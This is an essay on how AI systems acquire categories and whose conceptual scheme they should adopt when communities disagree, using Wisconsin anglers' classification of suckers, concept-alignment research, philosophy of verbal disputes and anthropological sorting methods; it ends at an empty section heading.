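# Whose Conceptual Scheme an AI Should Adopt When People Disagree About Categories

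## Why an AI system has to use somebody's categories

People who live side by side and know the same animals equally well can sort them into different kinds. An AI system that labels photographs, gives advice or answers questions also needs categories to sort things into. Where people's categories differ, whoever built the system has favored some people's categories over others', perhaps without noticing.

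Suckers are a family of freshwater fish common in Wisconsin. In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues asked experienced local fishermen to sort the fish of the area. The European-American experts counted suckers as "garbage fish", but experts from the Menominee, a Native American people with a neighboring reservation, did not.

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a white sucker and asks an assistant what it is and whether to keep it. Calling it a "garbage fish" sides with one group of neighbours against the other. Minnesota and Wisconsin variously use "rough fish" and "under-utilized fish", according to St. Croix 360's *Fish scientist with St. Croix River roots seeks to restore respect*, and the second term implies that people should use the fish more. "A member of the sucker family" sounds neutral and is probably the safest short answer, but it comes from the biologists'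 scheme, which also puts the large carp in the minnow family, where the Wisconsin experts rarely put it. It also doesn't tell the user whether to keep the fish.

People can disagree strongly over the choice of word. The Nature Conservancy's *The End of Trash Fish* (2021) called "trash fish" a human construct based on one set of cultural values, and described how a scientific paper was ridiculed for tracing the category to colonialism, racism and sexism. The essay also claimed that Indigenous languages have no word for "trash fish". That may be true, but 5 of the 16 Menominee experts, speaking English, described some group of fish as undesirable or garbage, compared with 12 of the 16 European-Americans. The Menominee experts did not include suckers in that group.

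### Categories, concepts and schemes

A *category* is a set of things that somebody treats as going together, such as panfish or garbage fish. A *concept* is what that person knows or believes about the category, including how to recognise a member, what members are like, and what to do with one. The same category can go with different concepts. Medin and colleagues give the example of the woodtick, which picks out roughly the animals people call mammals, but does so by detecting butyric acid, with no idea of live birth or fur. Two people can likewise draw the same boundary for different reasons.

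People may also categorise without using definitions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's proposal that they categorise by *prototype*, a set of properties that members of a category typically have. A penguin has enough of these properties to count as a bird, though an odd one. If that is right, many categories have no sharp boundary, and two people can agree that robins are birds and still disagree about less typical cases.

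A *conceptual scheme* is the set of categories, and relations between them, that a person or group uses to divide up a subject. A *folk taxonomy* is a community's everyday classification of living things or other items into nested kinds, such as brook trout within trout and trout within fish. Researchers reconstruct a folk taxonomy by questioning *informants*, people whose answers serve as evidence of what a group believes or how it classifies things. Calling someone an informant does not imply that their answers are correct.

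### How a system acquires a scheme

A language model acquires a conceptual scheme indirectly, through the text on which developers train it, the labels that people attach to examples, and *post-training*, the later stage in which developers adjust the model's behaviour using judgements of its answers.

Training starts with text, which makes up most of the material. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public internet material, data obtained through partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide. The model basically learns to predict the next word. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this produces categories, which isn't obvious. The researchers invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a branching tree, so that entities on the same branch had more properties in common.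 They then continued training existing language models on text that included sentences pairing entities with properties, at about 2–4% of the total, but never showed the models the tree. One extra property appeared with only one entity. After training, the models gave that property a higher probability for the entity's nearest neighbour in the tree than they gave to comparable properties of more distant entities. When the researchers removed the shared properties, the difference disappeared.

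So a model can learn a classification that its training text never states. If most writing about suckers mentions them alongside fish that anglers throw on the bank, the model may apply to suckers whatever else it has learned about those fish. Sobotka and colleagues also trained models on a second taxonomy that regrouped the same entities. The models gradually lost the first taxonomy, and they learned the second less well than models that had not learned an earlier one. These taxonomies were small and tidy, while real ones overlap and have exceptions. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that further training on a neglected community's texts would simply add its scheme alongside the existing one.

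The wording of training text matters as well as its content. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) examined 199 pairs of a category and a feature, from yellow lemons to national and gender stereotypes, in openly available models and their training data. The more often the data stated the bare rule ("airplanes are fast"), the worse models were at adjusting to context, such as a broken engine. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers also trained a small model from scratch on simple stories containing invented categories. Verbatim repetition again reduced flexibility, and a mixture of examples, exceptions and contexts improved it. By the same mechanism, a model trained on many repetitions of "suckers are trash fish" might respond poorly to a family that smokes and eats them.

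Labels are a more deliberate way to give an AI system categories. Before workers tag any pictures or messages, somebody writes the list of permitted tags and the rules for applying them. The technology news site Futurism reported on guidelines from Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose contractors help train commercial language models. The document, last updated in July 2024, covers subjects such as hate speech and medical advice. Many workers in this industry live in the Philippines, Pakistan, Kenya or India, and they may have their own ideas of where advice about health becomes medical advice, but their job is to apply the company's definition. Even when a label is applied well, the system can learn a different concept from the one intended. One image classifier learned to attach "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves.

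In post-training, people typically compare answers and pick the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes such preference data as a proxy that developers use because they cannot write down precisely what people want. A rater who prefers an answer containing "garbage fish", perhaps because it sounds like a real angler, also favors that category, even though nobody asked the rater about categories. When developers use another AI model as the judge, that model's conceptual scheme influences the choice in the same way. OpenAI also reports growing use of synthetic training material, some of it generated with its own models, which can also pass an existing scheme on to new models.

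It is unclear how far any of this changes a model's concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) point out that human feedback acts on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how it affects concepts. For example, a model could stop using the phrase "garbage fish" but still recommend that people throw suckers away.

Users can specify their own categories in the prompt. In the nonsense-taxonomy experiments, models followed the prompt's grouping over the one from training when the prompt contained enough examples. But users have to know that the model's categories differ from theirs, and shared vocabulary can hide the difference. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of a request to make a poster "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester has in mind bold shapes and little text, the AI system produces bright cartoons,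 and both readings fit the words. The requester then has to guess from the output which part of the interpretation went wrong.

If a developer leaves an AI system's categories to training, the likely result is a scheme that no community holds. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) asked models questions that people don't normally ask, such as whether an olive is a vehicle, and compared the answers with people's. Models put "words" in categories such as vehicles and clothing, and classed things from non-weapon categories as "weapons". The researchers linked some of these oddities to problematic behaviour with implications for safety.

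### Concepts before values

Most discussion of AI alignment is about how to get AI systems to act on people's values. Rane and colleagues (2024) argue that concepts have to come first, because people hold and express their values in terms of concepts. They imagine an adult and a young child dividing juice between a tall glass and a wide one. Even if both want a fair split, they cannot agree on what that is, because the child thinks the taller glass holds more. Similarly, an AI assistant told not to waste fish can do little with that instruction until it has some view of which fish are worth keeping.

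An earlier paper gives the claim a mathematical form. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, work with *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer watches what someone does and infers what they are after. Call the observed path ζ and the person's rewards (how much they value each outcome) R. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R).

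To judge how likely a path is for someone with given rewards, the observer needs to know where that person thinks each step leads. Standard methods assume that people plan with the true map of the world, T. Rane and colleagues allow for a simplified map, T′, which they call a *construal*, and have the observer infer map and rewards together:

P(R, T′ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T′) × P(R, T′).

In their example, Alice wants coffee. She much prefers the bakery to a fast-food place, but she gets fast food when the bakery lies behind buildings she wrongly believes are locked.

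Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 95% of the time Alice goes to her favourite among the places she thinks she can reach. Two observers start out undecided about whether she prefers the bakery or the fast-food place. The first assumes that she knows about the unlocked doors, and the second is undecided about that too. Over three trips, she goes to the fast-food place twice, when the bakery is behind the buildings, and to the bakery once, when the way is clear. The first observer now gives only a 5% probability to her preferring the bakery, while the second gives about 90%. The first is confidently wrong about what Alice values because of a mistake about what she thinks is there.

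Rane and colleagues also put a ceiling on the damage. The gap in performance between what the two kinds of observer learn to do is at most

γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D,

where Rmax is the size of the largest reward, D is the largest mismatch between T and T′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0.9 the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and at 0.99 it is 9,900, so a small conceptual mismatch can in principle do a great deal of harm when the future weighs heavily. A ceiling doesn't tell anyone how large the typical error is. The researchers therefore ran simulations in mazes where some walkers overlooked passable squares, called notches. In the hard case, where the preferred goal was usually out of reach without notches, the observer that ignored construals got the walker's preference wrong with confidence. The one that modelled them got it right.

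One hundred people then watched replays of the paths and judged whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In three of the four scenarios, at least 98% inferred the preference correctly. In the hard one, 70% did. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the model that included construals and at 0.757 with the model that didn't, though correlations from only four scenarios are weak evidence. The instructions had told participants that walkers might fail to notice the notches. So people can use a hint about someone else's concepts, but even with the hint, 30% got the preference wrong in the hard scenario.

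Something similar may happen among anglers in Wisconsin. In *Why Folkbiology Matters*, Medin, Ross and colleagues (2006) found that Menominee and European-American communities largely share values about fishing but perceive large differences, and that European-Americans' perceptions of the Menominee are especially inaccurate. They suggest that the stereotypes stem from different models of nature. An angler who regards suckers as garbage fish has to find some reason why a neighbour would take one home.

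I think "prerequisite" overstates the case.

In the 2023 model, the observer infers concepts and values together from the same behaviour, so neither strictly comes first. But it still seems true that an observer who assumes everyone shares its concepts will misread what some people want.

A bigger difficulty is that the maze has a right answer. A notch is open, and a walker who treats it as a wall is mistaken. Neither group of Wisconsin experts has made that kind of mistake about suckers. The 2024 paper proposes to hold AI systems to the understanding expected of "a reasonable human agent", and it considers a person from a region without apples who might lack the usual concept of an apple. A conversation can fill that gap in experience. But the fishermen on both sides have decades of experience and are presumably reasonable, so the standard gives an assistant no way to choose between them.

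### Aggregating schemes and tracking them

A designer with several schemes can *aggregate* them, combining them into one, or *track* them, recording who holds which. For example, an assistant that aggregates stores one classification of the white sucker, while one that tracks records that many European-American anglers in the area class it as a garbage fish and that Menominee fishermen generally don't.

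Aggregation is simpler, and sometimes the job requires it, as when a database has one field for the type of fish. But the outcome can depend on who was surveyed. Of the 32 experts in the Wisconsin sorting study, 17 described some group of fish as undesirable or garbage, so a majority vote would keep such a category. If the study had included another 16 Menominee experts who answered like the first 16, the count would have been 22 of 48, and a majority vote would drop the category. If the designer then discards the individual answers, the result is a *collapse*, in which one scheme replaces several and no record remains that they differed.

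Tracking preserves the disagreement but requires more data and longer answers. Someone still has to decide which groups get an entry, and what the assistant should tell a user who has given no hint of belonging to any of them and just wants to know whether to keep the fish.

Cultural consensus models estimate which answers a group shares and how well each member knows them, using only the agreement among their answers. These models might help a designer find out whether there is one scheme to adopt or several to track. Research on folk taxonomies might show where to expect differences and why they arise, but neither method can establish that an AI system ought to use a widely shared scheme.

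## Work out what kind of disagreement it is

A designer who finds that people label the same thing differently can't yet conclude that they have different conceptual schemes. Suppose two people look at the same photograph of a white sucker, and only one of them ticks "garbage fish". That person may simply have clicked the wrong box. There are at least five possible explanations, and they call for different responses. Each has its own test, starting with the cheapest:

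1. Someone answered carelessly or misread the question. Ask the same people again and see whether their answers hold.
2. Someone lacks a relevant fact. Supply the fact and see whether the answer changes.
3. They use one word with two meanings. Ban the word and see whether they still disagree.
4. They know the same things but organise them differently. Ask them to group the items without the contested word and see whether the groups still differ.
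5. They disagree about how people ought to use the word. Offer each side a word of its own and see whether both accept.

More than one explanation can be true at once, so it's worth running the later tests even if an early one finds something.

### Careless answers

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call variation between labellers *noise* when it obscures the true label of an item, and *signal* when it comes from the labellers' own beliefs and experiences. How much of each to expect depends on the task. How often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so a different count is a mistake. Whether a remark is sexist depends partly on who is reading it, and here Kraus and Kroll want developers to keep the disagreement. Deciding what counts as a "garbage fish" seems more like judging whether a remark is sexist than like counting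 names.

Some answers are noise even in subjective tasks, and the most direct way to check is to ask the same labeller again. If a labeller ticks "garbage fish" for a photograph on Monday but not on Tuesday, under the same instructions, a colleague's disagreement on Monday means little. A labeller who gives the same answer both times may still have misread the instructions, so Kraus and Kroll recommend small pilot studies in which researchers look at the disagreements and ask whether clearer instructions would remove them.

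But clearer instructions can also remove real disagreement, because labellers will apply whatever rule they get. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. They focused so hard on getting labellers to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime show, *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted. So it's better to retest people under the old instructions before writing new ones.

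Raw agreement can also mislead. Suppose two labellers each tag 10 of 100 photographs as garbage fish, and their answers match on 86. If they had tagged at random at those rates, they would still have matched on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Kraus and Kroll recommend for two labellers, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

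That is low, but a low kappa doesn't reveal whether the labellers were careless or had firm and different views.

### Missing facts

A labeller might call the white sucker a garbage fish because he thinks nobody can eat it. The designer can test this by telling him that some families smoke it or, better, by giving him a piece. If he drops the label, the disagreement was at least partly about a fact. He may instead accept that people eat the fish and still call it garbage, in which case he has another reason for the label. The test can mislead, because he may not believe what he hears or may change his answer to be polite. The designer's own label needs the same test, because the designer may be the one who lacks the fact.

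Some disagreements that look like matters of taste are factual. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, the psychologist Celeste Kidd suggested that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy because they haven't lifted one. Weighing a penguin would help resolve that disagreement, but not one about whether penguins are majestic.

### Banning the word

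The philosopher William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Everybody agrees about how the man and the squirrel move, but whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

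Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, uses this case to introduce a definition. A dispute over a sentence S is *verbal* when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S, and the dispute over S arises wholly because of that. People often can't say what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't need definitions:

1. Bar the use of T, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence S′, in the words that remain, over which the parties have a non-verbal disagreement that is part of the original dispute.
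3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute isn't wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

Roughly, the disagreement over S′ is "part of" the dispute over S if agreeing that S′ is true would lead reasonable parties to agree that S is true, and agreeing that S′ is false would lead them to agree that S is false. People who argue over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree about what happened without using the word "murderer", but those who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

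Imagine two anglers, Dale and Ruth. Dale says that white suckers are garbage fish, and Ruth says they aren't. A moderator bans "garbage fish", "trash fish" and "rough fish" and asks them to carry on. The conversation could go at least three ways.

- Dale says that hardly anyone nearby keeps suckers. Ruth agrees, but says that they are good smoked and that nobody should waste them. Dale agrees with that too. He meant fish that anglers seldom keep, while she meant fish not worth keeping, so the dispute was verbal.
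- Dale says that suckers eat so many trout eggs that they ruin the trout fishing, and Ruth denies it. They disagree about a fact, and a fisheries biologist may be able to help.
- They agree about the eggs and the taste, but Dale thinks it's fine to leave a sucker on the bank and Ruth thinks it's wrong. Better definitions won't settle this.

Chalmers's remedy for the first conversation is the *subscript gambit*, which gives each meaning its own name. The white sucker is garbage₁ (seldom kept) but not garbage₂ (not worth keeping), and both anglers can accept this. An AI assistant could do the same in ordinary English by saying that suckers are good to eat, though most local anglers don't keep them.

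Chalmers allows one exception to the test. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave speakers unable to state even a real moral disagreement. He thinks this seldom happens in English, but it could easily happen on a labelling form, where a tick box for "garbage fish" may be the only vocabulary available. Designers who want to use the test have to let people answer in their own words.

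Agreement can be merely verbal too. Dale and a third angler might both tick "garbage fish" and mean different things by it, and the dataset would record a match. So the ban is also worth trying on some of the people who agree.

### Same facts, different groups

In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he mentions its lungs and warm blood. Chalmers treats Ishmael's disagreement with the biologist Linnaeus as broadly verbal, because the two could agree on everything else about whales.

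But this could be true in two ways. Ishmael might use "fish" for anything that is shaped like one and lives in the sea, and otherwise think of whales much as Linnaeus does. Or he might also group whales with cod in his thinking. To find out, someone could ask him to sort pictures of animals into groups, or tell him that a whale has caught some disease and ask which other animals are likely to catch it. If he still puts the whale with the cod, he differs from Linnaeus in how he organises what he knows, and giving him a new word won't change that. The Wisconsin fish experts are probably a real example of this kind of difference, since both groups have long experience with the fish and still sort them differently.

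The same person can group things in several ways. Dale may sort fish by where he catches them and still be able to sort them by ancestry for a biology exam. So it helps to say what the grouping is for, and to ask each person to try the other's grouping. If both can do it, they differ only in which grouping comes to mind first. That difference still matters to an assistant, because it usually has to answer without asking the user to sort anything.

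Miranda Vilchis similarly recommends that philosophers separate disputes about terms from disputes about concepts, and both from disputes about what exists.

### How people ought to use the word

Suppose Dale and Ruth have the first conversation, in which they turn out to agree about everything, and the moderator offers them the terms "garbage₁" and "garbage₂". Dale accepts, but Ruth refuses, saying that if people keep calling suckers garbage in any sense, somebody will throw the fish on the bank.

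In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call this sort of dispute a *metalinguistic negotiation*. In their simplest example, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and no rule fixes how hot a chili must be to count as spicy. Each says something true by his or her own standard, and by saying it also pushes for that standard. They argue over the standard because cooks who agree that a chili is "spicy" tend to stop adding spice.

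Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word and so don't contradict each other. On their account, people who disagree must accept things that nobody could rationally accept together, but their sentences need not literally state those things. The two cooks may mean different things by "spicy", but Oscar accepts that they should use the word for this chili, and Callie accepts that they shouldn't. Those views conflict even if neither cook states them.

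In a higher-stakes example from Plunkett and Sundell, two people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses the United Nations definition, which includes severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The other uses a definition the US Justice Department once used, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Even if they agreed on every detail of what happens to the prisoner, it would still matter a great deal which definition a court or a content filter used.

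Ruth's objection fits this account well. She disputes what people should call suckers, not any fact about them. When officials choose "under-utilized fish" over "rough fish", they are arguably taking part in the same negotiation. Under Chalmers's test, the dispute would still be verbal, because he excludes disagreements that bear on S only through how to use T. But he thinks some verbal disputes matter, and he gives "torture" and "marriage" as examples of words whose application can change people's lives. So the two accounts are mostly compatible. Chalmers's test can establish that Dale and Ruth are arguing about a word, and Plunkett and Sundell explain why Ruth might be right to keep arguing.

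Not every dispute about values should be treated this way. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about value. The third conversation between Dale and Ruth supports the claim that they aren't necessary, because the anglers there could agree on what to call a sucker and still disagree about leaving one on the bank. An assistant that switched to "under-utilized fish" would not address that disagreement.

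### Could two schemes have nothing in common?

All these tests assume that one person can find out how another person's categories differ. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) attacked the view that two schemes might be too different for this, with nothing said in one translatable into the other. Philosophers associate this view with the word *incommensurable*.

Davidson first ties schemes to languages, so that two people with different schemes speak languages that don't translate into each other. He then asks what would make a wholly untranslatable activity a language. The usual answers are that a language organises the world (or experience) or fits it.

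It makes no sense to organise a closet without arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. Likewise, someone who claims that a foreign language organises the world differently has to pick out the things it organises, and that takes concepts both languages share.

Davidson argues that a theory which fits all possible evidence is a true theory. An alien scheme that fit all possible evidence would then have to be "largely true but not translatable". The best account of truth he knows, from the logician Alfred Tarski, explains when a foreign sentence is true by translating it. He thinks nobody understands what it would mean to call a scheme true if it can't be translated.

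This last step is the most doubtful. An archaeologist can have good reason to think an undeciphered script records a language, and even that tax records written in it are mostly accurate, without being able to read a word. Davidson could reply that the archaeologist already assumes the writers counted sheep and jars much as other people do. That seems right, and it's hard to think of a human community for which no such assumption would hold.

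Davidson's treatment of partial differences is more useful to a designer. Suppose a ketch sails past, and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands.) The friend may have misjudged the boat, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more likely. The listener can only work this out by assuming that the friend is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat. Davidson calls this assumption *charity*, and he thinks interpreters have to make it.

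So Davidson's argument, if it works, rules out the idea that Menominee and European-American fishermen live in separate worlds that neither could describe to the other, but it doesn't rule out local differences. Davidson accepts that people can make sense of a failure of translation when most of the translation succeeds. Dale and Ruth can point at the same fish and agree on where it spawns and what its mouth looks like, so they have plenty of common ground for describing how their categories differ. That is enough for them to have different conceptual schemes in the modest sense of different sets of categories.

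Davidson also holds that no principle or evidence can force anyone to decide whether people differ in their beliefs or in their concepts. If Dale learns that suckers are good to eat and stops calling them garbage fish, there may be no answer to whether he corrected a belief about suckers or changed what he means by "garbage fish". But evidence can still make one reading more plausible, as the friend's good eyesight does, and that may be all a designer needs. It's useful to know that supplying the fact ended the disagreement, however we describe the change in Dale's mind.

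Davidson also doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme. He says that if it makes no sense to call schemes different, it makes no sense to call them one either. His argument therefore doesn't support a designer's assumption that everyone shares the designer's categories.

### How much ordinary concepts vary

People can easily disagree about "garbage fish" because the term is partly an insult. Penguins seem less contentious. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tested for agreement among 1,799 people in the United States. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and judged which of two others from the same set was more similar to it. They judged all 36 possible pairs twice, each time guessing how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

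People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so random clicking can't explain most of the differences between them. Marti and colleagues put agreement between people at 50% on average, with a range of 33% to 62%, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But these figures can't be the rate at which two random people give the same answer. If a share p of people choose one of two options, that rate is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The clustering they did next is better evidence of disagreement.

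They treated each person's 36 answers as a list and looked for clusters of people with similar lists, without fixing the number of clusters beforehand. Their model starts with a preference for few clusters. It gives a division of people into clusters of sizes x₁, x₂ and so on a prior weight proportional to

(x₁ − 1)! × (x₂ − 1)! × …

For four people, one cluster of four has a weight of 3! = 6, while two pairs have a weight of 1, so any split needs support from the answers. The researchers also allowed for inconsistency with a setting α, which makes two answers from the same cluster match with probability (α + 1)/(2α + 1). At their value of 0.16, this is 1.16/1.32, or about 88%, the same rate at which people matched their own answers.

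With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many more variants exist in the population, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In its simple form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of clusters found among n people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. For example, if 100 people fell into 10 clusters, of which 4 had one member and 2 had two, the estimate would be about 14. Using a refined version, Marti and colleagues got estimates of up to about 50, and they conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants.

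That count may be too high. The researchers excluded nobody and assumed everyone was equally inconsistent, so a careless minority could have added extra one-person clusters. The estimated chance that two random people share a concept is more reliable, because it depends mostly on the big clusters. It was 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. Kidd, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was around 12% for penguins.

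People tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even when almost nobody did. Their guesses were reliably higher only for the answers with the most agreement. So a designer can't rely on labellers to say which categories are contested.

In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions based on those adjectives, such as whether a finch is smart. When asked the same question again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time. The clustering gave 6 to 11 variants for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, close to the earlier numbers. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

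As Marti and colleagues acknowledge, people may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals. The same could have happened with "similar" in the first experiment. A dolphin is like a salmon in shape and like a seal in being a mammal, so two people with identical beliefs about dolphins could choose differently. The study is therefore good evidence against carelessness as the main explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between missing facts, double meanings and different ways of organising concepts. It also doesn't suggest that people's concepts have nothing in common, since, as Scientific American put it, no one confuses penguins with albatrosses.

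### Hard cases and lasting differences

Perhaps people differ mainly because some examples are hard to classify. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tested this with cartoon faces in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025). First, 253 people adjusted the faces to look as happy, sad or ambiguous as possible, working one feature at a time and each passing the result to the next person. Then 684 others rated 1,028 of the faces for six emotions.

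People did disagree more about ambiguous faces. When the researchers combined the ratings into positive and negative scores, the average distance between two people's scores was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, against 0.72 for happy faces and 0.71 for sad ones. But people also disagreed about clear examples. Their ratings of how happy a face was varied more for happy faces than for ambiguous ones. They agreed more on how sad the happy faces were, so it may be easier to agree on what a word doesn't apply to.

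Participants rated the faces on a sliding scale, so two people could disagree about how happy a face was while both calling it happy. Liu and colleagues adjusted for differences in how people used the slider, but they report no repeat ratings, so some of the variation on clear faces could be noise. Marti and colleagues repeated their questions, but within a single session, when people may remember their earlier answers. Neither study can show whether someone who finds penguins more like whales than eagles today will still think so next month. A designer who plans to rely on people's recorded categories for years should ask at least some of those people again after a few weeks.

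## Collect people's categories and predict where they will differ

Labels on a form show how people apply categories that somebody else chose. Anthropologists have three fairly simple methods for finding out which categories people use themselves: free listing, pile sorting and yes-or-no questions. They work best in that order, because free lists supply the items to sort, and the reasons people give while sorting supply wording for the questions.

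### Free listing

To collect a free list, a researcher names a category and asks someone for all the members they can think of. Ross and Medin, in *Ethnography and Experiments*, did this with 130 Tzotzil Maya adults in Zinacantán, in southern Mexico. Tzotzil has no word for "plant", so the interviewers asked about categories it does have words for, such as trees, vines and grasses. When someone ran out of trees, the interviewer asked once more for others and then asked what each one is used for. An interview took about fifteen minutes.

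The lists contained 71 kinds of tree. More than 100 people named each of the three most common kinds, but 18 kinds appeared on only one list each. Women named slightly more trees than men (9.7 against 8.5), and several of the trees that women were more likely to name are mostly used as firewood, which women gather. Ross and Medin think men and women differed because many men have left traditional farming for jobs such as driving taxis, while women's work has changed little. So a free list shows which trees come readily to mind, and someone who leaves out a tree may still recognise it in the forest.

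How much two people's lists agree depends on whether shared omissions count. Ross and Medin counted two people as agreeing about a tree if both named it or if neither did. By that rule, two people who each name ten trees and have none in common still agree about 51 of the 71 trees, or 72%. Counting shared omissions makes some sense, since a tree that neither person mentions is probably not prominent for either of them. But Ross and Medin report that agreement drops dramatically if only shared mentions count, so a designer should look at both figures.

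Free lists can also show whether a category is worth asking about. If Wisconsin anglers list kinds of fish for ten minutes and nobody mentions "garbage fish", the category may be more the designer's than theirs.

### Pile sorts

In a pile sort, people group cards that show or name the items. Atran, Medin and Ross (2004), in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, describe a version that produces nested groups:

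1. Lay out the cards and ask the person to put together those that "go together by nature into as many different groups as you'd like".
2. Ask the person to lump piles into bigger ones, and repeat until they say that no further grouping is natural.
3. Restore the first piles and ask the person to split them into smaller ones.

Suppose Ana and Ben each sort five animals: a horse, a cow, a bat, an owl and a tapir (a stout forest animal related to the horse). Ana first makes two piles, one with the horse, tapir and cow, and the other with the bat and owl. She combines these into one pile, then returns to the original two and splits them, separating the cow from the horse and tapir, and the bat from the owl. Ben first makes a pile of farm animals (horse and cow) and a pile of forest animals (tapir, bat and owl). He also combines his piles into one. When asked to split the original piles, he separates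 the tapir from the bat and owl but keeps the farm animals together.

To turn the piles into numbers, give each pair of animals a distance of 1 if they are still together after the splitting, 2 if they are together only in the first piles, and 3 if they come together only after the lumping. Ana's distances are above the diagonal here, and Ben's are below it:

| | Horse | Tapir | Cow | Bat | Owl |
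|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horse** | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Tapir** | 3 | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Cow** | 1 | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| **Bat** | 3 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| **Owl** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – |

Each half of the table is one person's *distance matrix*, with ten distances. Ana's average 2.5 and Ben's average 2.4. If a is Ana's distance for a pair and b is Ben's, the correlation between them is

r = Σ(a − 2.5)(b − 2.4) / √[Σ(a − 2.5)² × Σ(b − 2.4)²] = 1 / √(4.5 × 6.4) ≈ 0.19.

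A correlation of 1 would mean that their distances rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. So Ana and Ben agree very little overall, although both put the bat closer to the owl than to the horse. The ten distances come from only five animals, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Real studies use more cards and correlate every informant with every other. A consensus model then analyses the resulting table of correlations.

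### "Similar" or "together by nature"

Ben's sort resembles some that researchers got from the Itza' Maya, a people of the Guatemalan lowlands. Medin and Atran report in *The Native Mind* that the researchers first asked which animals were most "similar", and the answers agreed poorly. Some people put horses with cows because tapirs don't carry loads, while others put tapirs with cows because nobody eats horses at festivals. In interviews, though, the Itza' described the horse and the tapir as companions by nature. When the researchers asked which animals "go together by nature", the sorts resembled taxonomies from other parts of the world. American students sorted in much the same way with either wording.

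Suppose Ben, given the new wording, makes the same first piles as Ana and doesn't split them. His correlation with her rises from 0.19 to 0.91, though he knows no more about animals than before.

The grouping is much older than the experiment, which eases the worry that the researchers changed the question until they got the answer they expected. In the sixteenth century the Itza' identified the newly arrived horse as a kind of tapir, and they still call the horse *tzimin* and the tapir "forest *tzimin*". I find this convincing evidence that the Itza' have such a classification, but it doesn't show that they use it for most purposes. Their answers about "similar" animals suggest that they often think about how they use the animals instead. An assistant that helps people plan a festival might do better with the sorts the researchers set aside.

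In *Alternative ways of representing Zapotec and Cuicatec folk classification of birds*, Alcántara-Salinas, Ellen and colleagues (2013) asked 28 people in each of two villages in Oaxaca, Mexico, one Zapotec and one Cuicatec, to sort 33 animal cards by overall similarity, usually without suggesting what should count. The villagers also used many criteria, including shape, habitat, food, behaviour, and whether an animal helps or harms humans. An owl could go with the omen animals, the night animals or the meat-eaters. The researchers concluded that a tree diagram misrepresents how the villagers think about animals. They may be right, but they asked in Spanish and about similarity, so we can't tell how much of the contrast with the Itza' comes from the wording.

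Lumping and splitting can also make a person's categories look like a tree when they aren't one. A card can lie in only one pile at a time, so a person who thinks of the owl as both an omen and a meat-eater has to choose. Designers can reduce this problem by asking people to sort the same cards several times and to explain each pile.

### Yes-or-no questions

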